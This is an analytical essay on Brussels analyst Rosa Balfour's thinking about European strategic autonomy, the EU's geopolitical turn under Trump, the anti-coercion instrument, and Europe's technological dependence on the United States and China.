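# Rosa Balfour on European strategic autonomy and technology

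## What does Rosa Balfour mean by European strategic autonomy?

European strategic autonomy is the capacity of the European Union (EU) to decide and act independently. Politicians and officials first discussed it in relation to defence, but since the coronavirus pandemic they have also applied it to the economy, health and technology. Rosa Balfour, a political analyst in Brussels who has followed the idea through most of that change, broadly shares the aim but is impatient with the slogan.

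Balfour directs Carnegie Europe, the Brussels centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. She researches the relationship between domestic politics and Europe's global role, according to her Carnegie biography, *Rosa Balfour*. She studied history at Cambridge and has a doctorate in international relations from the London School of Economics. Before joining Carnegie, she was a senior fellow at the German Marshall Fund of the United States, which works on transatlantic relations, and ran the Europe in the World programme at the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank.

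Her argument rests on how the EU divides power. Member states control their own defence and make common foreign policy only when their governments agree, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, runs trade policy for the whole bloc. Most members also belong to NATO and rely on the United States to defend their territory. In her chapter of *Geopolitics and Economic Statecraft in the European Union*, by Balfour, Baroncelli and colleagues (2024), Balfour calls this split a "disjunction". A policy that uses trade or investment for security purposes does not belong wholly to either system of government, and strategic autonomy now consists largely of such policies.

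### The definition of 2019

The Council, where national ministers meet, approved the term "strategic autonomy" in November 2013, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *European Strategic autonomy and Spain's interests*. The EU Global Strategy, a foreign policy doctrine of 2016, developed it further. All twenty-eight member states at the time, including Britain, authorised work on that strategy. During Donald Trump's first presidency, doubts about American reliability gave European defence projects new momentum, but many governments feared that strategic autonomy would undermine NATO by duplicating its efforts, according to the Centre for European Reform's *European strategic autonomy and a new transatlantic bargain* (2020). In its history of the term, the Institute for Security and Development Policy (2025), a Stockholm research institute, says strategic autonomy became "politicized"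 between 2017 and 2019.

Balfour defined strategic autonomy in *The European foreign policy in a hostile environment* (July 2019), an article she wrote for The Progressive Post when, according to her author's note, she was still at the German Marshall Fund. Her definition has three parts: the ability to take and carry out decisions on defence, the ability to conduct military operations autonomously, and an industry capable of supporting both. European governments that wanted to send troops to a neighbouring country in which Washington had no interest, for example, would need all three. They would have to agree on the mission, command and move the force themselves, and equip it without waiting for a foreign supplier's consent.

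This was the standard meaning at the time, not one Balfour invented. Its merit is that it can be checked against facts. Catherine Hoeffler, a political scientist who wrote the defence chapter of the 2024 Carnegie report, gives figures for the industrial part. She reports that after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, 78 percent of member states' military purchases came from outside the EU. American suppliers accounted for 80 percent of that share, or roughly 62 percent of all purchases. Hoeffler also counts seventeen different main battle tanks in EU armies, compared with one in the American army.

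Even if Europeans agreed on this level of autonomy, Balfour wrote in 2019, it would take "a generation" for Europe to affect world affairs. She gave political reasons for this estimate but no calculation. Threats near Europe had done little to bring governments' strategic views together, and the populist radical right was starting to undermine the EU's existing external policies. She preferred to build on the EU's strengths. It was the world's largest trade bloc and donor, had a currency it could use politically, and had a record in climate policy, mediation and defending international rules. She thought military autonomy responded to current insecurities in European societies but had little to do with what gave the EU its standing abroad.

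In her 2024 chapter, Balfour writes of the EU's "need to invest" in defence against the Russian threat, which partly answers the objection that trade and mediation do not stop an army. She still considers this investment a departure from the norms on which governments built the union, and one that they have yet to justify to their publics.

### From defence to health and welfare

Balfour wrote in the same chapter that by 2024 strategic autonomy had "ballooned" from a controversial debate about security into a concept that included the economy, health and welfare. Balfour (2020), in *Europe's Global Test*, had already described an emerging vision of autonomy that had more to do with Europe's general resilience than with its geopolitical position, and that included European technology, a greener economy and citizens' well-being. The pandemic had pushed governments towards central direction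 of the economy, and economics was where the EU had most influence.

The idea had moved towards the strengths she recommended in 2019, but she still had doubts. In that same essay she wrote that "European sovereignty" and strategic autonomy in defence looked like "empty ambitions", given Europe's divisions and its reluctance to spend. In *European Strategic Autonomy and the Biden Presidency*, a collection of short expert opinions by Balfour, Brix and colleagues (2021), she called the wider framing "imprecise" and warned of a "Europe first" trap, in which the EU would use its market to protect itself while the new American administration was offering to repair international rules.

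In *Working With the Biden Administration* (2021), Balfour treats the debate about strategic autonomy as shorthand for a quest for greater independence from the United States. None of her Carnegie articles from 2020 and early 2021 formally defines the term, and this passage comes closest. The articles also make an argument about that independence, directed at a position some European politicians were then taking. In November 2020 Germany's defence minister, Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, declared that "illusions of European strategic autonomy must come to an end" because Europeans could not replace America as a security provider. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called this a "historical misinterpretation", as the Jacques Delors Centre (2020) recorded, and Poland's defence minister sided with Kramp-Karrenbauer.

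Balfour thought the quarrel was misconceived. She wrote that month in *Europe's High Expectations for a U.S. President Joe Biden* (2020) that there was "no either-or". She also blamed "lazy transatlanticism", Europe's habit of leaving responsibility to Washington, for holding the EU back. Her best evidence, in the 2021 collection, is that France and Poland both invest in defence, but France wants strategic autonomy and Poland opposes it. If more autonomy meant less alliance, one would expect countries that invest in defence to take the same side. Washington had also spent years asking Europeans to do more. Asked to rate from zero to five the risk that Joe Biden's election posed to European autonomy, Balfour gave it a one and named divided Europeans as the bigger danger.

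European autonomy is compatible with the American alliance, but Balfour did not claim that this made the autonomy real. In *How Europe Can Engage With U.S. President Joe Biden* (2021), she wrote that talk of strategic autonomy "rings hollow" on defence and on conflicts in the EU's neighbourhood, where the EU still depended on the United States.

### The word "open"

Once autonomy covered the economy, it conflicted with the EU's commitment to free trade. Two prime ministers on opposite sides of that argument, Pedro Sánchez of Spain, a socialist, and Mark Rutte of the Netherlands, a liberal, tried to settle it. On 24 March 2021 they published a "non-paper", the Brussels term for an informal document meant to start a discussion. The news service Agence Europe, in *Spain and the Netherlands insist that EU's strategic autonomy does not mean isolationism*, reported it as a stand against disguised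 protectionism.

The *Spain-Netherlands Non-Paper on Strategic Autonomy While Preserving an Open Economy* starts from the same political, operational and industrial dimensions that Balfour had listed. It then turns to the "asymmetric dependencies" exposed by the pandemic, in which Europe needs a supplier far more than the supplier needs Europe. In response, the two governments proposed more varied suppliers, strategic stockpiles, some production at home and closer scrutiny of foreign investment. They ruled out economic protectionism and wanted autonomy to foster "greater resilience and interdependence" rather than independence. They described autonomy as "a means for this, not an end in itself". They listed thirteen relevant policies, including migration, taxation and the international role of the euro.

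Balfour gave her reading of "open strategic autonomy" in late 2024, on Carnegie Europe's podcast episode *Europe's New Economic Statecraft*. She said that when strategic autonomy grew to cover everything, people on the trade side began to suspect it of protectionism, and that "open strategic autonomy" was the compromise between governments that leaned that way and governments keener on free trade. The Commission adopted it too. Sánchez and Rutte, the two signatories, fit her account well, but the compromise was older than their paper. In October 2020 the European Council, where national leaders meet, had already made "achieving strategic autonomy while preserving an open economy" a key objective of the union. Sánchez and Rutte were spelling out a formula that every government had agreed to. Banco de España (2021), Spain's central bank, observed at the time that there was no full consensus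 about what the formula implied.

Researchers from Spain and the Netherlands later took up the non-paper's weakest point in the Elcano Royal Institute's *A Spanish-Dutch view on open European strategic autonomy*, under the heading "Where does autonomy start and openness end?"

### Why she avoids "European sovereignty"

Macron did much to put strategic autonomy into the European debate and then, as Balfour noted on the podcast, gradually came to prefer "European sovereignty". The host, Rym Momtaz, suggested that Germany liked the second phrase better. Balfour was not sure of his reasons, and suspected that the phrase itself came out of think tanks in search of something catchy. Her objection to it is short. Sovereignty is a legal concept, the EU does not have it, and European sovereignty is therefore "a bit of a contradiction in terms". (She has the same complaint about technological sovereignty.)

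Three years earlier, she had objected on different grounds. In *Against a European Civilization*, Balfour (2021) connected the phrase with Macron's talk of a "project of European civilization". She wrote that European sovereignty was the political embodiment of that supposed civilisation, and strategic autonomy "the policy outcome". She feared that this rhetoric would alienate minorities in Europe and make the EU less attractive to everyone else. She and Sinan Ülgen, a Carnegie colleague who works on trade and digital policy, raise a third doubt in the introduction to the 2024 report. They write that the gulf between ambition and economic reality in technology, innovation and defence is so enormous that "sovereignty" may be the wrong word.

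Of these objections, only the legal one applies to "sovereignty" but not to "autonomy", because the EU can become more or less able to act without anyone settling who holds final authority over Europeans. If high ambition and low capacity disqualify "sovereignty", they also disqualify "autonomy", as Balfour's own remarks about empty ambitions imply. The complaint about civilisational rhetoric also applies to both words.

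Erik Jones, a political economist and nonresident scholar at Carnegie Europe, made an aside on the same podcast that bears directly on her legal point. For Jones, European sovereignty is about where Europeans "locate the ultimate right to take decisions", and some decisions only work if they are made at the European level. His example was the trade agreement with Mercosur, a group of Latin American countries. Macron was furious when Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, signed it, although the Commission had its own powers in the matter. "Everybody wants European sovereignty as long as Europe agrees with them," Jones said; when it does not, they want a national veto.

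On this view, the EU can have sovereignty in trade but lack it in defence. A lawyer on Balfour's side could answer that governments transferred those trade powers by treaty and so still hold the underlying authority. This is legally fair, but it would not have helped Macron much over the Mercosur trade deal. Jones's version has the practical advantage of drawing attention to the veto, which often blocks European plans. Balfour does not disagree with him on this, since her chapter calls for a new bargain between member states and EU institutions over who governs what.

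### Autonomy and interdependence

In the 2024 Carnegie report, eleven authors examined how the EU is adapting to a changed international order in fields where economic and foreign policy meet. Its main subject is economic statecraft, the use of economic means for foreign policy ends. In *Europe's Fledgling Economic Statecraft and the Trump Challenge*, Balfour and Ülgen (2024) illustrated the term with an extreme case: Trump, then president-elect, had just threatened Canada and Mexico with higher tariffs unless they did more to stop drug trafficking and irregular migration.

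Such threats work because the target depends on the country that makes them. Analysts call this weaponised interdependence. Ülgen has since applied the term to supply chains, and in *From Trade Dependence to Geopolitical Leverage* (2026) he argues that the EU's real vulnerability lies in imports whose suppliers are growing more concentrated and harder to replace. In their introduction to the 2024 report, Balfour and Ülgen reject framing Europe's choice as one between autonomy and interdependence.

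Part of their reason is that the EU depends on trade more than the United States does and, as Balfour said on the podcast, "cannot be isolationist". The other part is that Europe's protective measures affect third countries, often without much thought in Brussels about how. The EU's charge on carbon-intensive imports is meant to support its climate policy, but developing countries see it as "green protectionism". If enough governments act this way, each has more reason to withdraw from cooperation, and the trading rules the EU relies on weaken. Jones, in his chapter, doubts that the global economy will survive the present competition for autonomy.

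Balfour and Ülgen want the EU to relearn "the strategic management of interdependence". Jones explained the idea with the example of a car whose parts come from several countries. The economies involved already work together, but they can do so in a coordinated way or at cross purposes. The proposal's weakness is that coordination requires willing partners. Balfour partly acknowledges this at the end of her chapter, where she writes that a new balance between international cooperation and European security "may be out of reach" in such a disorderly world.

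### Can so broad a term guide a choice?

In defence, the 2019 definition of strategic autonomy gives a government something to measure, but it is hard to see how the term could settle policy disputes in other areas, such as subsidies. Between March 2022 and August 2023, the Commission approved €733 billion in state support, half of it German. In early 2024, it let Germany match a foreign subsidy so that a Swedish battery maker would invest there instead of in the United States. Strategic autonomy can be cited both by a minister who supports that decision because they want batteries made in Europe and by a minister from a smaller country who opposes it because they see German money distorting the single market, since the Spanish-Dutch paper lists both industrial policy and fair competition among the things that autonomy requires. Balfour and Ülgen concede in their conclusion that open strategic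 autonomy leaves "much room for ambiguity, discretion, and problems of definition".

The term's vagueness has been useful, because without it Sánchez and Rutte might never have signed the same document. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found in *Independence play* that even governments with reservations about strategic autonomy want the EU to develop more capabilities. Practical work can therefore go ahead while the argument over the label continues, which is a reason to think the label matters less than its promoters suppose.

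Balfour seems to agree. She said on the podcast that the "bottom line" of all these phrases is to encourage Europeans to take their fate in their own hands, which is too general to determine a tariff or a procurement rule. She thinks a decision about purpose is missing. In January 2021 she complained that the debate had dealt less with "what Europe wants to be" than with how to balance between rival powers. In her 2024 chapter, she still asks for a clearer vision of the EU's norms and goals.

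## What does she say about Europe's geopolitical awakening?

Europe's "geopolitical awakening" is the idea that the pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the EU start to act as one power among others. Balfour used the phrase in two articles that year, four months apart, and her tone changed between them.

In March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Balfour wrote in *What Russia's War in Ukraine Means for Europe* that Europe's wake-up call had "finally" come on 24 February. Observers had used that term for many earlier events, including the Yugoslav wars, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Russia's annexation of Crimea, but in her view none of them had changed European policy nearly as much. Her most striking example was Germany, where each party in the governing coalition dropped a long-held position within days: the Social Democrats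 their policy of engagement with Moscow, the Greens their opposition to defence spending, and the liberals their opposition to public debt. She wrote that Europe would not have considered such a turnaround if the Kremlin had kept to subversion and limited fighting in eastern Ukraine.

Balfour expected the shift to outlast the emergency because the invasion had put member states "on the same page". This was too hopeful, at least about Hungary. By 2025 she was reporting that the EU could agree on Ukraine only as a group of twenty-six, without Hungary. She ends the article by warning that the awakening must not lead to "a more introverted gaze", with Europeans building up their own capabilities and neglecting everyone else. Thirty-five states had just abstained on a United Nations resolution condemning Russia. Kenya's ambassador supported Ukraine but compared Putin's attempt to redraw borders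 with the way colonial powers drew them in Africa, which Balfour took as a scathing comment on European double standards.

In *Europe's Geopolitical Turn Needs a Democratic Reboot* (July 2022), Balfour put "geopolitical awakening" in quotation marks. She set it beside *Zeitenwende*, German chancellor Olaf Scholz's word for a historical turning point, and "Hamiltonian moment", which likens the EU's joint borrowing to Alexander Hamilton's pooling of American states' debts. She found EU leaders' rhetoric "rather repetitive". They spent the 2010s repeating EU founder Jean Monnet's saying that crises forge Europe, she wrote, while "very little was forged".

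She blamed three weaknesses that leaders had left alone. The economies of the eurozone's core and periphery had not converged, which set advocates of austerity against advocates of burden sharing. Governments disagreed about threats, above all about Russia. And the quality of democracy was declining within the member states, on which the EU relies for much of its own legitimacy. She saw progress on the first two. Leaders had broken eurozone rules in 2020 to create NextGenerationEU, a recovery fund, and the war was narrowing the disagreement over Russia. Democracy was the neglected one. Citing the Economist Intelligence Unit, she wrote that Europe and North America had the worst-performing democracies since 2006, although Europe was still among the most democratic regions in the world. (A region that starts near the top has further to fall, so the comparison says more about direction than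 about level.)

### Four supports of the EU order

Balfour developed this worry about consent in her chapter of the 2024 Carnegie report. Scholars usually assess the EU's legitimacy by asking who has a say in its decisions, whether its officials are accountable and whether its policies work. She thinks this approach focuses too much on institutions and misses the ideas that make people accept a political order. She proposes four sources of legitimacy instead, and argues that the EU's economic statecraft strains all of them.

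One problem is the balance between EU and national power. For decades, governments agreed unanimously to hand certain powers to Brussels, but the appetite for further transfers faded after French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution in 2005. Since then, the Commission has gained influence mostly through emergencies. It bought vaccines during the pandemic, although health is not an EU power, and EU institutions found extraordinary ways to finance military aid to Ukraine. Screening foreign investment and protecting essential industries would require governments to accept even more interference from Brussels. Money is another problem. The EU budget is capped at about 1 percent of the union's GDP, but Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, estimated in 2024 that Europe needed €800 billion a year to avoid a "slow agony".

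The second source is a set of shared norms, chiefly those of the single market, which raised the EU's GDP by 2 to 5 percent according to estimates she cites. The single market is meant to let a company in a small or indebted country compete on the same terms as one in a rich country. Subsidies undermine this when only some governments can afford them. State aid in the EU tripled between 2015 and 2021, and Germany accounted for half of the €733 billion that the Commission approved in 2022 and 2023, though it produces about a quarter of the EU's output.

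These figures count approved aid, which is the most governments may spend. They also start just after the invasion, when governments were protecting companies from soaring energy prices, so some of the aid was emergency relief rather than a new industrial doctrine. The Jacques Delors Institute (2025), a think tank, accepts that such schemes eased short-term disruption but warns that continuing them risks entrenching fragmentation in the single market. It recommends giving the Commission a larger role in choosing major industrial projects, so that merit counts for more than a government's ability to pay. This would restore the norm Balfour worries about, but only by moving more power to Brussels, which would add to the strain on the first source.

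Her third source is a consensus among parties. Christian democrats, social democrats and liberals were able to build the EU together partly because its technical character kept arguments about states and markets out of view. Industrial policy brings those arguments back. Macron, the strongest advocate of intervention, belongs to the liberal family, which still values free trade. The radical right is also divided, with free traders in the Netherlands and Sweden and protectionists in France and Italy, but most of its parties are hostile to EU powers. A nationalist may therefore agree that Europe should protect its industries but refuse to let the Commission monitor investment, which would leave the protection patchy.

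The last of the four is the EU's standing abroad. The EU presented itself as proof that trade and common rules could bring peace to a continent. Complaints of green protectionism conflict with that image, and Balfour warns that the EU's export controls, investment screening and support for semiconductor and clean-technology factories could breach or bend World Trade Organization rules. Because the EU helped write those rules, bending them would damage its standing more than it would damage that of a government that never claimed to follow them.

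The chapter shows where the strain falls better than it shows how much the EU can bear. Balfour offers no measure of legitimacy, and public opinion has not followed the strain closely. She noted in April 2025 that the EU was polling well, and thought this was probably because of Trump. Citizens may dislike how the EU makes decisions and still want its protection when the alternative looks worse.

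### The case she made in 2025

Trump's return to the White House changed the problem, because the 2022 awakening had taken place under American leadership. Balfour dates the new shock to the weeks between Trump's phone call with Putin on 12 February 2025 and his televised humiliation of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on 28 February. In *Europe Tried to Trump-Proof Itself. Now It's Crafting a Plan B* (2025), she compares the behind-the-scenes reaction to a "frantic free jazz jam session". Governments had prepared for Trump with flattery and promises of money, but now had to plan for a hostile partner in an economic relationship she values at $9.5 trillion and 16 million jobs.

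That article and *The Case for Europe* (2025), published a month earlier, describe what would make up a stronger Europe. Ukraine comes first, as Europe's "first line of defense". Britain and France were organising a "coalition of the willing" to plan further military support. The coalition let most European states work together without waiting for EU unanimity, and it brought Britain back into European security after years of quarrels over Brexit.

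On defence, she welcomed plans to spend more than 3 percent of GDP but warned that spending alone would not make Europe more capable, because its defence industry and procurement were so fragmented. She wanted a more European NATO, with EU money used to encourage governments to buy compatible equipment. She also wanted governments to tie the spending to economic and technological renewal. The single market would grow by admitting Ukraine, Moldova and the Western Balkan countries and by drawing Britain, Switzerland and Norway closer. The EU would also look for new trade partners. It had concluded talks with the Mercosur countries in late 2024 and agreed with India to finish a trade deal by the end of 2025, after two decades of stagnation.

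Balfour points out that most of this programme already existed in official reports. She focuses on why governments do not carry it out, and sees three obstacles.

The deepest obstacle to Europe's geopolitical awakening is attachment to the United States. Generations of officials, especially in Britain, Germany and northern and central Europe, built their careers around the alliance, and Balfour expects their habits to slow decisions on nuclear deterrence and intelligence sharing. She calls this "a cognitive as much as an economic point". The attachment also means a friendlier signal from Washington could halt the awakening.

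The radical right is the second obstacle, and Balfour's judgement of it hardened quickly. In 2024 she wrote that its electoral gains had not, until recently, enabled it to shape policy. By March 2025 she was pointing out that some of these parties were in coalition governments and others sat in the European Council, where Hungary systematically undermined EU policy on Russia and Ukraine. That September she published *The European Radical Right in the Age of Trump 2.0* with her Carnegie colleagues Stefan Lehne and Elena Ventura. The paper's title links the movement's fortunes to US politics, as she had in April when she wrote of disruptive forces in Europe that embrace "Trumpian world views".

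The third is weak government. Few European leaders have comfortable majorities or much public support, and the EU cannot make up for this because member states must carry out many of its decisions. A prime minister with a majority of two or three seats will hesitate to raise taxes for defence, whatever EU leaders agreed in Brussels.

### Venezuela, Greenland and the anti-coercion instrument

Two crises in January 2026 tested how far European governments had moved. After American forces abducted Venezuela's authoritarian president, Nicolás Maduro, most avoided condemning the operation, and only France, Norway and Spain were more explicit. In *The Cost of Europe's Weak Venezuela Response* (2026), Balfour attributes this caution to fear that Trump would turn to Greenland next or abandon Ukraine.

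She rejects two arguments for staying quiet, that principles are a sign of weakness in an age of power and that the United States has broken international law so often that the law was never real. She argues mostly from European interests. If great powers may do as they like in their own regions, Denmark has little claim to Greenland and Ukraine little claim to its territory, and borders could come into question in the Balkans, Cyprus or even Spain. European governments also need partners in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and silence damages their credibility there.

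There is some tension in how she uses the term "sphere of influence". In March 2025 she suggested that the European Political Community, a forum of EU and non-EU states, could become the skeleton of "a European sphere of influence". In the Venezuela article she accepts that the EU has "some kind of sphere of influence" but criticises the idea when the US pursues one. She distinguishes the two by consent, since countries apply to join the EU and its rules bind its large members too. That difference is real, but countries that want access to the European market without joining the EU have less say over the rules than "consent" suggests.

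Trump did turn to Greenland next, threatening extra tariffs on eight European countries that resisted an American takeover of the island. According to Bruegel's *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026), six of them were EU members that had sent troops there in solidarity with Denmark, and the planned increases were 10 percent from 1 February and 25 percent from 1 June. Some governments then considered the anti-coercion instrument, an EU law in force since December 2023. It allows a collective response when a country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to push a member state into "a particular choice" (Euronews, 2026).

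According to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument*, the idea dates from Trump's first presidency, when he imposed tariffs on European steel and aluminium. The immediate trigger came in 2021, when China retaliated informally against Lithuanian trade in a dispute over Taiwan. Lithuania was too small to answer China alone, and existing trade law offered little against pressure that Beijing did not announce. Under the instrument, the Commission first examines a case, normally within four months. Governments then vote on whether the pressure amounts to coercion. The vote is by qualified majority, which is weighted and gives no single country a veto. If talks fail, the EU can impose tariffs or restrict services, investment and access to public contracts.

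With the first tariffs due within weeks, the EU was unlikely to complete that procedure in time. It never had to, because Trump withdrew the threat at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Balfour's Guardian article of 24 January was headlined "The EU Finally Used an Economic Threat Against Trump", and the rest of the headline credited the markets with his climbdown. In May, on Carnegie Europe's *Will Europe Ever Stand Up to Trump?*, she said that European leaders had "mooted" the instrument, the markets had picked up on it, and Trump had backtracked before anyone had to use it.

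On this account the threat worked through investors, who feared a trade war. Chatham House's *Trump's Davos speech backed off escalation in Greenland* (2026) concludes more confidently that the instrument can be "a powerful weapon". Balfour still calls it "untested territory", and her caution seems better founded. Investors may have been reacting to Trump's own tariffs as well as to Europe's possible reply, and we cannot separate the two effects from a single episode. The episode also complicates her Venezuela article, since the pressure that mattered was financial and there is little sign that appeals to the UN Charter moved Trump.

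The EU had passed up an earlier chance to use its economic weight. In July 2025 it accepted a trade agreement with the United States on unfavourable terms and left its planned deterrence tools unused. Kristeri (2025), of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, thought this signalled that "economic pressure works". On the May podcast, Lehne said that the Commission had prepared a €90 billion package of counter-tariffs but lacked support, because governments were protecting different industries and feared that a trade war would cost Ukraine American help. Balfour wondered whether Europe's trade and security experts had ever met to compare the two sides' strength. If they had not, the failure closely fits her 2024 argument: the EU governs trade and security separately, and Washington could use its strength in one to win concessions in the other.

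She now says that Europeans should stop trying to placate Trump, though she concedes that doing so in 2025 may have bought a few months of American engagement in Ukraine. Le Monde published her article "Dependence on the United States Is Deeply Rooted in the European Mindset" on 8 February 2026, and on the podcast she called this "cognitive dependence". She said that European military aid to Ukraine had begun to exceed American aid in January 2024 and that defence budgets had risen sharply since, but that Europeans still had no doctrine of their own for deterring Russia. She blamed blockages in the member states more than anything Washington had done.

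### Can democratic reform keep up with a crisis?

Since 2022, Balfour has argued that Europe cannot sustain its geopolitical turn without democratic reform at the local, national and EU levels. The obvious objection is that repairing trust in politics takes years, while a crisis can require a response within weeks, as Trump's tariff deadline over Greenland did.

Several of her own examples support the objection. She counts the pandemic recovery fund as an advance, although leaders broke their own rules to create it. The 2022 sanctions worked as a response because officials had prepared them before the invasion, and the coalition of the willing is useful because it avoids the EU's full procedure. *Show me the money* (2026), the introduction to a journal issue on EU economic governance, identifies a general trend towards flexible instruments and stronger executive and technocratic authority.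 Balfour concedes in the 2024 chapter that economic and security pressures "may require a stronger and more centralized executive".

Her claim is about what happens after a decision is announced, such as a summit's pledge to raise defence spending. Parliaments then have to vote the money every year for a decade, and a government that never persuaded its voters may lose office to one that cancels the plan. She wrote in 2025 that imposing measures "without national ownership" had failed before. The July 2025 trade agreement offers some support for this. Negotiators concluded it under pressure, and ten months later the European Parliament was still holding it up and the EU was debating clauses that would let it withdraw.

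The anti-coercion instrument suggests a partial solution. Governments and the European Parliament agreed its rules in 2023, before they knew which country they would use them against, so leaders facing a threat already have a mandate. Legislators could authorise other emergency powers in advance, with limits and expiry dates, although the instrument's own timetable shows that this does not guarantee speed.

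Giving voters more say might work against the Europe Balfour wants, because those who feel ignored could elect parties that oppose EU powers, as many already do. Balfour argues that populism is partly "a revolt against the way democracy is conducted", which implies that better democracy would weaken it. She gives no example of a country where this has happened, and she proposes reforms only in general terms, calling for more engagement with the public and a new "social and political bargain" over who pays for a stronger Europe.

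## How does she apply the idea to technology and AI?

Technological sovereignty means control over the technologies, infrastructure and rules that a society depends on. When it concerns data, software and online services, people usually call it digital sovereignty. Balfour mentioned it on Carnegie Europe's podcast in late 2024 as an example of how far talk of sovereignty had spread. To her it "seems a contradiction in terms", because technology "is by definition without borders".

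She did not develop the remark, but advanced computer chips show what she may have had in mind. American companies design many of them, factories in Taiwan make most of them, and those factories need machines from the Dutch company ASML. No country controls the whole chain. Even so, governments can restrict the flow of technology across borders. *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* (Ballesteros and Lundblad, 2026) describes how the US government imposed export controls on two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of their launch by the American company Anthropic. The government cited national security, but the decision caused a wave of concern about Europe's dependence on American companies. Balfour's remark is a good argument against self-sufficiency, but a weaker one against the more modest aim of having some control over the technology one uses.

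In their introduction to the 2024 report by Balfour and colleagues, she and Ülgen question the word "sovereignty" for a different reason, which is that Europe is so far behind in technology. If the problem is a lack of capacity, investment is the remedy, and the word may fit better in twenty years. The podcast remark concerns the concept itself, because if technology has no borders, no amount of investment will make Europe sovereign and the EU should drop the aim.

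The evidence for the capacity objection is stronger. Hoeffler recounts in her chapter of the report that the Commission proposed a European Sovereignty Fund for homegrown industry in 2022. By 2023 this had become a more modest scheme for strategic technologies, which could add €1.5 billion to the EU's defence-industrial funds. Balfour also assumes in her later proposals that Europe can improve its position by investing.

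### Two dependencies at once

Balfour described Europe's technological dependence most fully in 2026, when she hosted Carnegie Europe's *Can Europe Rival the United States and China?*. Her guests were Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, and Noah Barkin, who follows China's policies in Europe for the research firm Rhodium Group. As host, Balfour mostly asked questions, so her words do not always reflect her own opinions. But she concluded from both guests' remarks that Europe relies on the United States for technology, finance and artificial intelligence, and on China for industrial goods, green technology and exports. She called Europeans "asymmetrically dependent" on the two powers and said this made it "very difficult to understand what the priorities should be".

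Europe's dependencies on the United States and China would do harm in different ways. European companies constantly use American cloud services (rented storage and computing power) and would suffer at once if they lost access. Chinese solar panels would keep working if China stopped selling them, but European manufacturers that sell to China or need its minerals could lose customers and supplies at the same time.

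Reducing one dependency can also leave the other unchanged, or take money needed to reduce it. A government that wanted to run AI on its own soil with clean electricity would today probably buy American-designed chips and Chinese solar panels. Balfour raised a similar choice over batteries, which Europe can either subsidise at home or import from China. Subsidies might build an industry but would use public money that could otherwise go to data centres or air defence. She and Ülgen had warned in November 2024 that pursuing defence, climate and digital priorities together without enough investment could become "conflictual". They also expected Washington to demand closer alignment against China, which they describe as Europe's second largest trading partner. A government that runs its public services on American software would find it hard to refuse that demand.

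Member states do not share these dependencies equally. Balfour said on the 2026 podcast that China had targeted individual countries and tried to keep their dependence on it uneven. The transcript attributes the next lines to Barkin, but they appear to be the rest of Balfour's question, since they end with "What do you think?" and his answer follows. The speaker says that some countries need China as an export market and others as a source of investment, but that Europeans have moved closer together over five or six years, "at least in the analysis of what the problem is". If the words are Balfour's, she sees progress in how Europeans understand the problem but is less sure about their response.

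American policy then exposed a weakness in how the EU works. Balfour said Europeans had handled trade, security and technology rules "in silos", with the World Trade Organization (WTO) for trade disputes and NATO for defence. The Trump administration combined them into a single issue, which caught Europeans "wrong footed". This sharpens her 2024 point about a "disjunction" between trade and defence. A government that links these subjects can apply pressure wherever the other side is weakest. EU officials who enforce competition law have no authority to decide whether a case against an American company is worth a delay in American weapons for Ukraine, while defence ministers have no say over the case.

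### What she would do about it

Balfour's most concrete proposal is to combine higher defence spending with investment in the digital and green transitions. In March 2025, she wrote that this could bring "huge economic benefits", arguing that research, jobs and productivity would follow. She also made a political case for a joint programme, which she argued would stop defence, climate and digital budgets from undercutting one another and give Europeans a stake in the result. A month later, she added that innovation could help win public support for rearmament and offset its costs.

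She gives no example of such a programme, but secure communications for both armies and civilian companies would be one. The benefits depend on where the money is spent. According to Hoeffler's figures, member states made most of their military purchases from American suppliers after the 2022 invasion. If that continues, much of the research that Europe's larger budgets pay for will happen in the United States. The link to green investment is even weaker, because new tanks and missiles do little for the climate, so the case for a joint programme there is mainly political.

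Her second idea is to use the single market as leverage. On the 2026 podcast she called Europe an indispensable market for both the United States and China, and asked how Americans would manage without it. Bradford answered that many technology giants earn 20 to 25 percent of their revenue in Europe. That gives them a strong reason to avoid a break with Europe, though Europe would find it hard to shut out a company whose services it cannot replace.

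Partnerships with other countries could make Europe less exposed to either power. In April 2025, Balfour imagined the EU as a "node" in a worldwide network of trade and cooperation that would offer an alternative to American protectionism. She mentioned possible agreements with the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and the Philippines. That month she told an Indian news agency that countries were building a "web of relationships" to preserve global trade, according to The Tribune's *Other countries are rising to the challenge*. She added that resisting Washington would have negative consequences whether or not it succeeded: "Let's not be naive about this". New trade agreements are better suited to replacing American customers than American technology. A carmaker can sell more cars in India, but its engineers may still store their designs on an American cloud service.

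Finally, she wants to keep technology under rules that put human rights at the centre. In her clearest statement on technology regulation, she said on the podcast that a regulated, "human centric" technological environment was attractive "well beyond Europe". She was responding to Bradford, who had just defended the EU's rules and who coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way global companies adapt to them.

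Balfour had also asked Bradford whether this was a moment for pausing regulation, "doubling down" or leaping ahead to the rules that future technologies will need. She noted that even Mario Draghi now wanted to pause AI regulation. The question does not show that she supports any of the three options. Her answer about human rights suggests that she wants to keep the EU's approach, but she did not say which provisions she would defend or how she would enforce them against a company backed by the White House.

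### The costs she names

Balfour warned in 2024 that the European Chips Act, which encourages semiconductor production, and the EU's export controls could conflict with international trade rules. WTO rules allow a government to challenge foreign subsidies that harm its industries. They also generally forbid export bans, with an exception for security. If the EU invokes security whenever it considers a technology strategic, other governments can use the same exception to restrict exports of minerals or medicines that Europe needs. Balfour does not claim that the Chips Act has already broken the rules.

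She links the danger to "beggar-thy-neighbor" policies, through which governments pass their economic weaknesses on to other countries. Unequal subsidies can have the same effect between EU members.

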